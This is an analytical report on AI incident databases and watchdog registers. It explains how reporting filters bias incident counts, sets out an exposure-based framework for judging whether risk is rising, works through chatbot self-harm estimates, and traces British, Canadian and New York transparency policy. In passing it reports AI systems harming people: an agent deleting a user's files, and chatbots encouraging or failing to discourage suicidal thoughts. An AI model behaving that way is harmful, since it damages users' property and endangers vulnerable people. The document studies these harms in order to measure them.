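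Machines can also remove the caution that editors put in. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to read one article for each of 9,705 entries in the three databases and list what organisations had done in response. A second model checked 375 of the statements and judged 325 to be faithful to the article. Most of the other 50 had lost the source's hedging or attribution. The OECD uses a different process and may do better, but this kind of error is particularly damaging in a collection of allegations because it presents claims as facts.

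The AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database both rely mainly on news and trade media, and both let the public submit cases for editors to review, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). AIAAIC covers a wider range of cases, including controversies over job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

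*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the fields in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. AIAAIC has fields for country, sector, technology and purpose, which the AI Incident Database lacked at the time, so a researcher interested in Brazilian health care would do better to start with AIAAIC. Only the AI Incident Database had a field for the people harmed.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
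|---|---|---|---|
| How stories arrive | Submissions and editors' searches | Automatic news feed | Submissions, mostly of news |
| Who decides what counts | Editors | Language models | Editors |
| Dangers without an event | Separate "issues" | "Hazards" in the same list | Separate "issues" |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (spring 2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (spring 2026) | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |

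Kenwood is in all three databases, so a researcher who adds their totals together would count it three times.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Most harmful events never reach any of these databases. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event has to pass, and they argue that the losses multiply. The table applies this idea to two kinds of harm, using invented probabilities because nobody knows the real ones. Each probability is the chance that an event passes a filter after passing all the ones above it.

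| Filter | What has to happen | Robotaxi hits a pedestrian: chance | Left of 10,000 | Lender's model penalises some postcodes: chance | Left of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can see the harm | 0.9 | 9,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | 0.9 | 8,100 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Recording | A record of the harm exists and survives | 0.9 | 7,290 | 0.5 | 500 |
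| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.9 | 6,561 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.9 | 5,905 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 0.9 | 5,314 | 0.8 | 20 |

Even when nine in ten events pass each filter, the database misses nearly half of them. It misses far more in the lender's column, though none of the rates there is unrealistic. If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about 266 collisions for every case of unfair lending, and a reader could easily conclude that lending was safe.

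Editors can influence only the last two filters. In the lender's column, 9,950 of the 10,000 events are lost before there is a published report to find. If editors found every published report, the final number would rise from 20 to only 40. The other losses depend on whether victims can tell that software affected them, whether anyone keeps records and whether somebody talks. If an AI agent deletes a few of its user's files, for instance, the incident is probably lost at the disclosure filter, because the user has little reason to call a journalist.

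### Which events the databases favour

What enters an incident database depends on a small number of people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors made 84 per cent of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received. Most contributors apparently submit what they happen to read rather than searching systematically. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that seven submitters accounted for more than 70 per cent of the published incidents. If one of them lost interest or learned a new language, the contents of the database could change noticeably.

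In early 2026, Atherton went through Balkan and other southeastern European news and fact-checking sites, looking for incidents missing from the database. The 109 records added from February to April include nine alleged scams from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria that used fake videos or advertisements featuring local public figures. At least seven date from 2023 or 2024.

Scams and consumer fraud were the largest category in the batch, with 22 records, so about two-fifths of the category came from these four countries. A plot of incidents by date of entry would show a burst of Balkan fraud in spring 2026, although most of it happened well before then. The search also suggests that the database may be missing many incidents from other regions whose media nobody has searched.

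Allmendinger and colleagues warn that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Some of the imbalance is probably real, since those companies have the most users, but the databases alone can't show how much.

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tested whether a policymaker could use the databases to find out how AI affects American workers. By August 2024, the OECD monitor had tagged 600 US incidents since January 2023 as affecting workers, drawn from 6,744 news reports. The AI Incident Database had no such tag, so Ledford searched the reports attached to its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results and identified 57 incidents that concerned labour.

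The OECD and Ledford counted different things, so the tenfold difference between their totals doesn't mean the OECD found ten times as much harm. An algorithm assigned the OECD monitor's "workers" tag, which covered AI engineers under pressure as well as people whose jobs AI might replace. Ledford excluded speculative harms, disputes inside AI companies and the administration of unemployment benefits. The monitor marked 35 per cent of its worker incidents as future threats, compared with 25 per cent of all its incidents. Removing the future threats would leave about 390 worker incidents, which might still include duplicates.

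Entertainment was prominent in the OECD data, and Ledford points to the heavy coverage of the Hollywood strikes. Actors and screenwriters attract more reporters than warehouse staff do, regardless of how exposed each group is to AI. In entertainment, 70 per cent of the incidents affecting workers were future threats.

When Ledford searched the AI Incident Database for the keyword "scheduling", all six results concerned labour, but so few incidents could give only a narrow picture. A search for "compensation" returned 33 incidents, but only 11 concerned labour, because the word also appears in stories about consumer settlements. Whether an incident looked like a labour issue often depended on how a journalist had framed it, so policymakers could miss relevant records even when those records were accurate.

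In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database's editors reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that many didn't fit the idea of a single event with a clear victim. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, many children went into foster care and the government resigned. It is unclear when the algorithm's harm began or ended. The database treats the scandal as one incident, although each family's case could have been a separate one.

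Some systems fail repeatedly in the same way. Several crashes involving the same vehicle models each have their own entry, but some investigations group accidents together without enough detail to separate them. Some alleged harms have no identifiable victim. One record, for example, concerns a claim that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. A single incident in the total can therefore be a national scandal, a minor collision or a possible effect on public debate.

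Paeth and colleagues also argue that some facts can't be known. Nobody can rerun an event without the AI to see whether the harm would still have happened, so the but-for test always involves judgement. The company may not know the answer either, if it kept poor logs or lost them. Compulsory reporting would reduce this uncertainty but wouldn't remove it.

Researchers who study the records also disagree about how to classify them. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children, 86 per cent of them from the OECD monitor. For 112 incidents, the reports contained too little information to identify what kind of harm an individual child had suffered. After a pilot round, two team members independently coded the remaining incidents, and on a sample of 150 they agreed only moderately about what had failed. The team therefore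 treats its findings on causes as provisional.

Kenwood is one of their worked examples. They classify it as a reliability failure and list the lack of human confirmation before the armed response as a contributing factor. But ABC7 reported that school officials did check, and that their finding did not prevent the search. A school relying on the first version might add a human check, when ABC7's account suggests the more urgent need was to make sure the police received the result.

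### What the records can support

The databases can still show that a kind of harm has occurred and give a rough minimum number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded harm as a lower bound, and they argue that under-reporting is severe enough for this to hold for most harms even when a database overcounts some incidents. However, the accuracy of the minimum depends on how well the entries have been cleaned. The OECD's 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm supported a minimum of three cases, and even that number depends on the reports being accurate, because the records are allegations.

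The AI Incident Database also keeps detail that a statistic would leave out. Editors must save the full text of each report unchanged, so later readers can check a summary against the sources and notice omissions, such as the safety officials' finding at Kenwood. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, the guide tells editors to revise, reclassify or remove the record.

Incident numbers are a stable way to refer to the same event. When editors merge two records, the retired number redirects to the surviving one. The text behind a number can change, so a careful researcher also notes the date of access. A school board considering Omnilert's software can look up incidents 1250 and 1267, read the original reports and ask the company what it has changed since. The board would also need to ask how many alerts the software raises and how many are correct, because the database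 doesn't contain those figures.

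## Why incident counts alone do not show whether risk is rising

Omnilert's two false alarms in Baltimore County would mean one thing if the software had raised three alerts that autumn and another if it had raised 3,000. The same problem affects any trend drawn from an incident database, because the number of incidents recorded in a year is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harm recorded

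Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in its first year, one in 1,000 does harm, and 1 per cent of the harmful ones reach a database, which records 10 incidents. The next year exposure quadruples, the developer cuts the rate of harm to one in 2,000, and growing press interest raises the recorded share to 1.5 per cent. The database gains 30 incidents, three times as many, although each conversation is half as likely to do harm. Harmful conversations have still doubled, from 1,000 to 2,000, and that total is what matters to someone planning crisis services.

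People often read the raw count as if only the middle quantity could change. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 under a heading about accelerating harm, and treats the increase as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work. The count grew by about 56 per cent in the first year and 55 per cent in the second, so the percentage growth rate did not rise.

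Usage seems to have grown much faster than incidents. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) averaged four series on incidents, including lawsuits and AI Incident Database records, and five on usage, including ChatGPT's weekly users and business spending on AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.3 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80 per cent. The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 versions that left out one or two series.

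The evidence that incidents fell relative to spending is fairly convincing, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The incident index mixes lawsuits with account bans, and spending doesn't measure the number of opportunities for harm. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall, of about an eighth. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. Even that is hard to interpret, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations.

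### When the recorded share changes

Self-driving cars in California offer a rare chance to check an incident database against fuller records. Companies testing them on public roads must report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025 in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The database gained at most four incidents in any month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions in a month.

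The two series were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and allowing for late news coverage made little difference. Some of the mismatch is probably due to scope, since the database also covers Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. But the collision reports also shifted in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, with no corresponding changes in the database. Incidents per million miles declined gradually while the monthly count stayed flat, although that decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

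Disclosing failures can also make a company look dangerous. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, warns that its counts reflect who publishes reports. Its largest block of records comes from a single research site, and companies with established disclosure programmes become more visible. Other harms rarely appear in the counts. Jiao and colleagues point out that dependence on a chatbot builds up slowly and rarely produces an event that anyone could report, so it could spread among children while the count stayed flat.

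### A framework for separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology to separate these quantities. The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to harm), the risk event (what to count) and the timeframe. For self-driving cars, their question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year.

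Whether risk is rising can depend on the choice of denominator. If people start having twice as many conversations with a chatbot, harm per user can rise while harm per conversation falls. For this reason, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that exposure should be part of the question from the start rather than corrected for afterwards.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

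1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases give only a minimum for harm. The framework doesn't estimate what share of harm is recorded, but comparing two periods cancels out reporting bias only if the bias is the same in both.

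The two trends place each question in one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

A question is unclassifiable if either trend is flat or too uncertain. The label "mitigating" can mislead, because total harm may still be growing.

Self-driving cars are the framework's strongest example. Companies filed 537 relevant crash reports with the US road safety regulator for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles. The classifier assigns 91 per cent to "mitigating". The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation that depends on the market share of Waymo, the largest operator. If Waymo's share was 68 per cent, the top of the paper's range, the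 industry drove only about 137 million miles that year and the rate would be 7.5, still lower than in 2024. Most of these crashes only damaged property, and deaths are too rare to measure over so few miles, so the result doesn't show that deaths fell.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main worked case is about conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. The incident databases are little help in estimating those numbers because they contain only a few individual cases from either year.

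One estimate of exposure uses ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI chatbots and the roughly 18 per cent of its users who are American. This gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot and every week gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

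The number of harmful conversations was estimated by multiplying each month's conversations by the share of undesired responses from ChatGPT's default model at the time. That share, inferred from OpenAI's figures, was about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. This gives totals of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

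Harm therefore grew about 1.7 times while exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell to (4 / 12) / (2.4 / 4), or about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, as 3/1.7, though the value it gives is nearly right.) The trajectory is "mitigating", even though the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million.

To allow for error, the classifier draws many random values around each estimate. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. The result was 58.6 per cent mitigating, 31.6 per cent unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent escalating.

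By the paper's formulas, harm per exposure falls clearly in about 82 per cent of the draws and rises clearly in about 14 per cent. The classifier then moves weight to "unclassifiable" according to how much the draws disagree about direction. This is cautious, but a reader who sees only the final percentages could easily mistake the 58.6 per cent for the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation.

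### How much depends on OpenAI's tests

The finding about safety depends almost entirely on how OpenAI's models performed in OpenAI's own tests. Harm is calculated as exposure multiplied by the share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share back, which was 60 per cent in 2024 and averaged 33 per cent in 2025. The user numbers affect the average only by giving the later, busier months more weight.

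OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The figure of 4 million harmful conversations is therefore probably far too high. The trend could still be right if the tests exaggerated every model's error rate by the same factor, but the evidence on whether they did is mixed.

Clinicians who compared responses for OpenAI found that the October 2025 model gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o. The drop assumed in the case, from 60 per cent to 8 per cent, is a fall of 87 per cent. If the October model's rate is 8 per cent, the clinicians' comparison implies a rate of about 17 per cent for GPT-4o.

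An outside test casts more doubt on the assumed improvement in August. According to Futurism, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found harmful content in 63 of 120 GPT-5 responses and 52 of 120 GPT-4o responses. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect its October improvements, but the two-thirds fall in undesired responses assumed in this case had already happened in August.

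The October improvement has better support, though its size varies with the test. On OpenAI's main self-harm evaluation, undesired responses fell from 23 to 9 per cent between the August and October models, a reduction of 61 per cent. On two other self-harm tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reductions were 47 and 44 per cent.

These figures also may not apply to other companies' chatbots. ChatGPT's share of users had fallen to about 60 per cent by the end of 2025, and 404 Media reported that researchers found Google's Gemini less likely than ChatGPT to answer any question about suicide directly. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what users tell them, may also behave differently.

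The first row below is the published case. Each of the other rows changes one assumption and then applies the paper's formulas and error margins, using approximate monthly user numbers where needed.

| Assumption | Harmful conversations, 2024 and 2025 | Harm per exposure in 2025 (2024 = 1) | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.4m and 4.0m | 0.56 | 58.6% | 31.6% | 9.8% |
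| Other companies' chatbots (40% of users) did not improve | 2.4m and 5.3m | 0.73 | 29% | 59% | 12% |
| GPT-4o's undesired share was 17%, not 60% | 0.7m and 1.7m | 0.85 | 13% | 79% | 8% |

Harm per exposure still falls in every row, so nothing here suggests that chatbots became more dangerous per conversation. But either change makes "unclassifiable" the leading result. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium, which looks too high when one company's choice of test can overturn the finding.

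The case also provides no evidence about 2026. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's testers found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Such tests can identify a weakness, but without usage figures they can't show how often teenagers encounter it.

### Attacks, scams and wrongful arrests

The framework cannot answer some questions. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial firms suffer data breaches after cyberattacks that use AI. In Verizon's annual reports, breaches at firms known to be large fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size, so the fall may be noise. No source recorded whether the attackers used AI.

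Exposure was even harder to measure, because it includes every failed attack. Breaches made up about 87 per cent of the recorded incidents at large firms in the first year and 96 per cent in the second. Banks are unlikely to stop so few attacks. They probably deal with failed attacks internally, so outsiders never hear of them.

Investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic AI-made video, images or voices) have the same gap. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but that was the first year the FBI's report had a section on AI. Older surveys suggest that about one fraud victim in 20 complains to an official or consumer body. Nobody counts the people who saw a fake video and ignored it. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would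 mean a rating of "mitigating", but they abstained from giving one.

Abraham and colleagues assessed deepfakes using a weaker substitute for exposure, the number of programmers who had starred eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They concluded that the harm had been persistently high since March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. Stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, not how many people scammers approach with it. Under the paper's full set of rules, the harm would also have qualified as "mitigated", but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to reduce it structurally.

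Wrongful arrests after face recognition errors were unclassifiable too, although nobody intends them. The most recent survey of how many American cities have police who use the technology dates from 2020. A current inventory such as the Atlas of Surveillance could help update that figure, but a list of agencies doesn't show how many searches each one runs.

### Usage data that would help

Developers already have some of the missing numbers, but they can't supply all of them because attackers also use freely downloadable models that no company monitors.

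| Question | What developers would have to publish | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm | Relevant conversations per month, by country, age group and model, and the share of bad responses in a random sample of them | What happened to the user afterwards |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Attempts to get help with attacks, including blocked ones, by type of target | Failed attacks, from the banks, and attacks using other models |
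| Deepfake scams | Suspected scam videos and voices made with their tools | How many people saw them, from social media platforms, and surveys of victims |

Developers can publish figures of this kind. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 confirmed "threat actors" who had misused its models between March 2025 and February 2026. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. A count of banned accounts alone would have the same problem as a count of incidents, because it rises when either misuse or detection increases. Developers would also need to publish how many accounts they checked and an estimate of how many cases their detectors missed.

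The definitions also have to stay fixed. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its later measurements might not be comparable with its earlier ones. It could largely solve this by applying each new method to a stored sample of old conversations and publishing both the old and new results. Outsiders could then tell whether an apparent improvement came from a safer model or from a change in the test.

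## Whether watchdog tracking has changed policy

Watchdogs build trackers to change how governments and companies behave, but it is hard to tell whether the trackers have had that effect. Journalists, lawyers and politicians are often pressing for the same changes, and officials seldom explain who persuaded them. Officials may also have been planning a policy before the tracker existed.

Anyone who credits a tracker with a decision needs some evidence of what would have happened without the tracker (the counterfactual). The table gives possible forms of that evidence for each of the main routes from a record to a decision.

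| Route | What would show that the tracker made the difference | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | A story rests on the tracker's data, and an official gives the story as a reason for acting | A reporter quotes the tracker's staff |
| Litigation | A claimant learned of the system from the tracker, or a judge relied on its entry | The tracker's builder also brings the case |
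| Legislative scrutiny | A minister or committee cites the tracker when changing a rule | A member cites it in a speech |
| An official register | Internal papers show that officials acted because of the tracker | The official register appears later |
| Withdrawal of a system | The operator gives the entry as its reason | A listed system closes |

### The British standard and PLP's register

Britain's case is the best documented. The government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, links the standard to scandals such as the 2020 exam-grading algorithm, which unfairly benefited private school pupils. In March 2022, a House of Lords committee recommended making participation compulsory. Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for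 a statutory duty* (2024) reports that the committee had found it "virtually impossible" to discover where and how departments used these technologies.

The Public Law Project (PLP) launched its own register in February 2023, so the register can't have inspired either the standard or that recommendation. PLP was already requesting documents in 2020, so its earlier research might have influenced people.

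| Date | Event | Official records |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The government publishes the ATRS | |
| March 2022 | A Lords committee recommends compulsory participation | |
| February 2023 | PLP launches its register with 41 tools | 6 |
| February 2024 | Ministers make the ATRS mandatory for departments | |
| March 2024 | PLP and others ask for a legal duty | 7 |
| 13 December 2024 | The Lords debate a bill on automated decisions | 9 |
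| 17 December 2024 | The government publishes a batch of records and defines which tools need one | |
| February 2025 | | 47 |
| May 2025 | | 59 |
| December 2025 | Departments meet a publication target | |
| April 2026 | | 125 |
| Mid-2026 | | 133 |

In 2023, ministers declined to write the standard into law. In a reply to a parliamentary question, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, they argued that legislation at that stage might stop the standard from keeping up with the technology. They also admitted that the government had "no comprehensive view" of the automated tools public authorities were using. PLP's register was then one of the few attempts to provide one.

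On 6 February 2024, the government made the standard mandatory for all departments through policy, not law. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) says the requirement came in the government's response to a consultation on its AI White Paper. Any organisation that took part in the consultation could claim some credit for the change.

Only one official record was added in the 13 months after February 2023, a Cabinet Office description of a tool for reviewing digital files. This suggests that PLP's register did not work by embarrassing departments. The mandate also did little at first, since departments and other bodies had added only two more records by mid-December 2024.

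The total then jumped to 47 records by February 2025, according to Computer Weekly, which noted that more than half had appeared since the start of the year. That means at most 23 existed at the end of December, so the increase began with the December batch and accelerated in the new year.

The jump followed bad publicity. In late November 2024 the Guardian reported that departments were not registering their AI systems. Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?* quotes Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, admitting to the newspaper that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent". Peers complained about the missing records on 13 December. *Government putting AI to work across its departments* (Horton, 2024) reports that the government published the new batch four days later, along with a policy on which tools needed a record.

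That timing suggests press coverage mattered, but officials had promised in August to name more tools shortly. Departments also have to draft each record and check it for sensitive information, so they had probably begun work on the December batch before the Guardian's story. The story may have sped up publication or prevented another delay. A new government had also taken office in July 2024.

Administrative measures can explain most of the later growth in the number of records. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes a promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool departments had identified by that March. Departments met the target. In July 2025, the service also began offering public bodies sessions to help them list their tools and write the records. The deadline and sessions would probably have increased the number of records whether or not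 PLP had a register.

### The claim of a campaigners' victory

In August 2024, officials confirmed that the official register would name more tools, including tools that campaigners had challenged over secrecy and possible bias. The Guardian called this "a victory for campaigners", in a passage quoted in Stuart's rightsnet thread. The challenged tools had uses ranging from detecting sham marriages to finding fraud and error in benefit claims.

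This promise is better evidence of PLP's influence than the total number of records, because it concerned the kinds of system that PLP had investigated. PLP had already argued, in a March 2024 letter to the science secretary, that departments were ignoring the standard. It cited its register to show that the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions used tools within the standard's scope, though neither had ever submitted a record. Without an outside list, ministers could more easily have replied that those departments had nothing to report.

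However, the letter came a month after the mandate and welcomed it, so it can't have caused the mandate. The signatories, who included trade unions, academics and a bishop, wanted a legal duty on all public authorities but did not get one. ADM+S Centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* noted in 2025 that Britain's official register still had gaps, even for high-risk systems that civil society groups had identified.

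The victory was therefore partial, and PLP shared it with journalists, peers and other campaigners. PLP's register probably made the standard harder for departments to ignore, but no public document shows that, without the register, ministers would have left the standard voluntary.

### Citations in Parliament and the courts

In January 2023, before it launched the register, Public Law Project told a House of Commons committee that it had gathered more than forty examples of automated decision-making in government (Public Law Project, 2023). It recommended learning from Canada and France, which already had compulsory transparency rules.

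The clearest parliamentary citation came in the December 2024 debate, when Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, was introducing a bill to require impact assessments and transparency standards for automated decisions in the public sector. He contrasted PLP's count of 55 tools with the nine official records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024). He said that PLP, Big Brother Watch and the Ada Lovelace Institute had provided the evidence and "underpinned my resolve".

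Clement-Jones gave PLP's register only a sentence and spent longer on Big Brother Watch's investigations, including its finding that a benefits algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error. An estimate of how many people a tool has wrongly flagged is probably more useful to a politician arguing for a new law than a count of tools, which shows that a government is being secretive.

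Another speaker, Lord Knight, cited a newspaper story from two weeks earlier about departments that had not registered their systems. The official count alone was enough to support that complaint, but Clement-Jones's comparison also depended on somebody outside government having found the missing tools.

The bill did not become law. Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024) lists the bill at first reading in the Commons, with its last activity on 7 February 2025. Even sympathetic peers had reservations. Baroness Lane-Fox, who chaired a panel advising the government on its digital services, warned that Canada had needed a lot of money and training to implement similar rules.

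Committees have also asked for more openness, though the register's influence on them is less obvious. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, recommended that the Department for Work and Pensions report to Parliament every year. The legal director of Public Law Project (PLP) said this fell short of what robust monitoring required, according to PLP's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns*.

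The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and found that people often don't know when AI affects them. PLP's register is meant to reduce that problem, but the summary of the committee's report doesn't mention any tracker.

No court judgment appears to have relied on the register. The First-tier Tribunal ruled on the marriage tool before the register's launch, and PLP's researchers already knew about the tool from their own requests when they threatened judicial review. A public entry would matter more in a case brought by someone who first learned of the system from the register.

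### Systems that operators withdrew

Litigation can stop a system even when there is no public inventory. In August 2020, two and a half years before PLP's register existed, the Home Office agreed to stop using an algorithm that sorted visa applications. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, had brought a legal challenge against it. Clement-Jones told peers that the algorithm had given people from favoured, mostly white countries a faster route.

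Walmart and Kroger each made a promise within about two months of appearing on Fight for the Future's face recognition scorecard, which is the strongest sign that a list itself changed an operator's policy. Few other explanations fit such a short interval. It is less clear whether either company had to switch anything off, and the promises didn't last.

Policy can also affect tracking. Local bans on face recognition made entries in the Atlas of Surveillance outdated, so a match between the Atlas and the bans wouldn't show that the Atlas caused them. To credit the Atlas with a ban, a researcher would need evidence that councillors used it before they voted, such as a citation in the minutes.

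### Canada's two registers

Canada's federal government published its official register in November 2025, 19 months after Joanna Redden's team announced the unofficial one. According to Das and colleagues, the government presented the register as a way to reduce duplication and help departments work more efficiently, though the timing is also consistent with watchdogs having shamed it into acting. The government had required agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems since 2019, so some of the necessary paperwork already existed.

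A government has little reason to credit its critics, so its stated motive doesn't rule out their influence. The evidence that outsiders contributed to the contents is better, since officials drew partly on access to information requests and parliamentary questions. It is unclear whether any of those requests came from Redden's team.

The briefing notes that ministers received from officials before approving the register could settle the question of motive. A researcher could request them under Canada's access to information law. If officials described Redden's register as a source of pressure, that would be much stronger evidence than the order of events.

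### New York's incomplete inventory

In New York State, publicity about missing AI systems has not yet produced a reliable inventory. In 2023, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the LOADinG Act, which governs how state agencies use AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version in late 2024 that lets the state redact details from the public inventory. A separate 2024 state policy required agencies to report AI that could directly affect the public.

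The state published the first results on 30 December 2025. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had disclosed anything, listing 19 programs in total, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use*. Reporters found some of the missing systems by comparing the inventory with contract records and earlier publicity. The Department of Motor Vehicles had listed tools for checking documents and translating forms, but not the face recognition it had used since 2010. Another agency had reported using Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but the State Police, which also used it, did not appear in the inventory at all.

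New York Focus's check was a good example of what a watchdog tracker makes possible, but the only policy change with a clear cause came from an official audit. The State Comptroller found that the state's guidance was inadequate and that agencies had received no training in how to identify AI. In response, the state's technology office updated its policy in March 2025. The Comptroller still predicted, correctly, that the inventory would miss some uses.

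In June 2026 the technology office narrowed the reporting requirement from "state entities" to "state agencies", without saying whether bodies such as New York City's transport authority still had to report. It also dropped a rule requiring some agencies to assess risks jointly with the office. Both changes weakened oversight, and nothing suggests that outside criticism led to either.

The office says it has since given agencies more documentation and training. Onondaga County, which had left its benefits chatbot out of the first inventory, told New York Focus that it would take part in the next, though it might have done so without the press coverage. The second inventory is due on 30 December 2026 and will be easy to check for the systems that reporters identified. If the motor vehicle department's face recognition is still missing, public embarrassment will have had little effect on that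 department.

In the similar case of New York City's hiring law, the city department agreed to specific changes only after an audit by the State Comptroller. The earlier study of missing bias audits may have helped prompt the Comptroller's audit. Auditors are among the most useful readers a tracker can have because they can inspect internal records and demand a formal response.

### What is known about the use of incident databases

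There is even less evidence that incident databases have changed policy. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, reports that a Guardian article by Aisha Down in February 2026 took up the database's analysis of deepfake fraud. The database's previous roundup of incidents had described such fraud as a default business model. The article gave the analysis a much larger audience, but Atherton doesn't report that any official acted on the article.

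There is clearer evidence that professionals want this kind of information. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and safety in industry, government, civil society and universities. They also received 44 replies to a questionnaire, 29 from people who had taken part in the consultations.

Of those who replied, 90 per cent rated the project's aims as "needed" or "greatly needed". About 80 per cent said they would apply its methods, and 95 per cent said they would use other people's results if the work was sound. The uses they had in mind included government research, advocacy, making the case for spending on AI governance and updating the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

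Those answers concern what people would do, not what any database has already led them to do. The questions were also about a new method for separating harm from exposure, which respondents could want because the existing databases hadn't been much use. Two-thirds of the respondents had already discussed the project with the researchers, and people who agree to a long conversation about incident monitoring probably value it more than their colleagues do. The survey is therefore good evidence that specialists are interested, but it can't show that an incident database has changed a policy.

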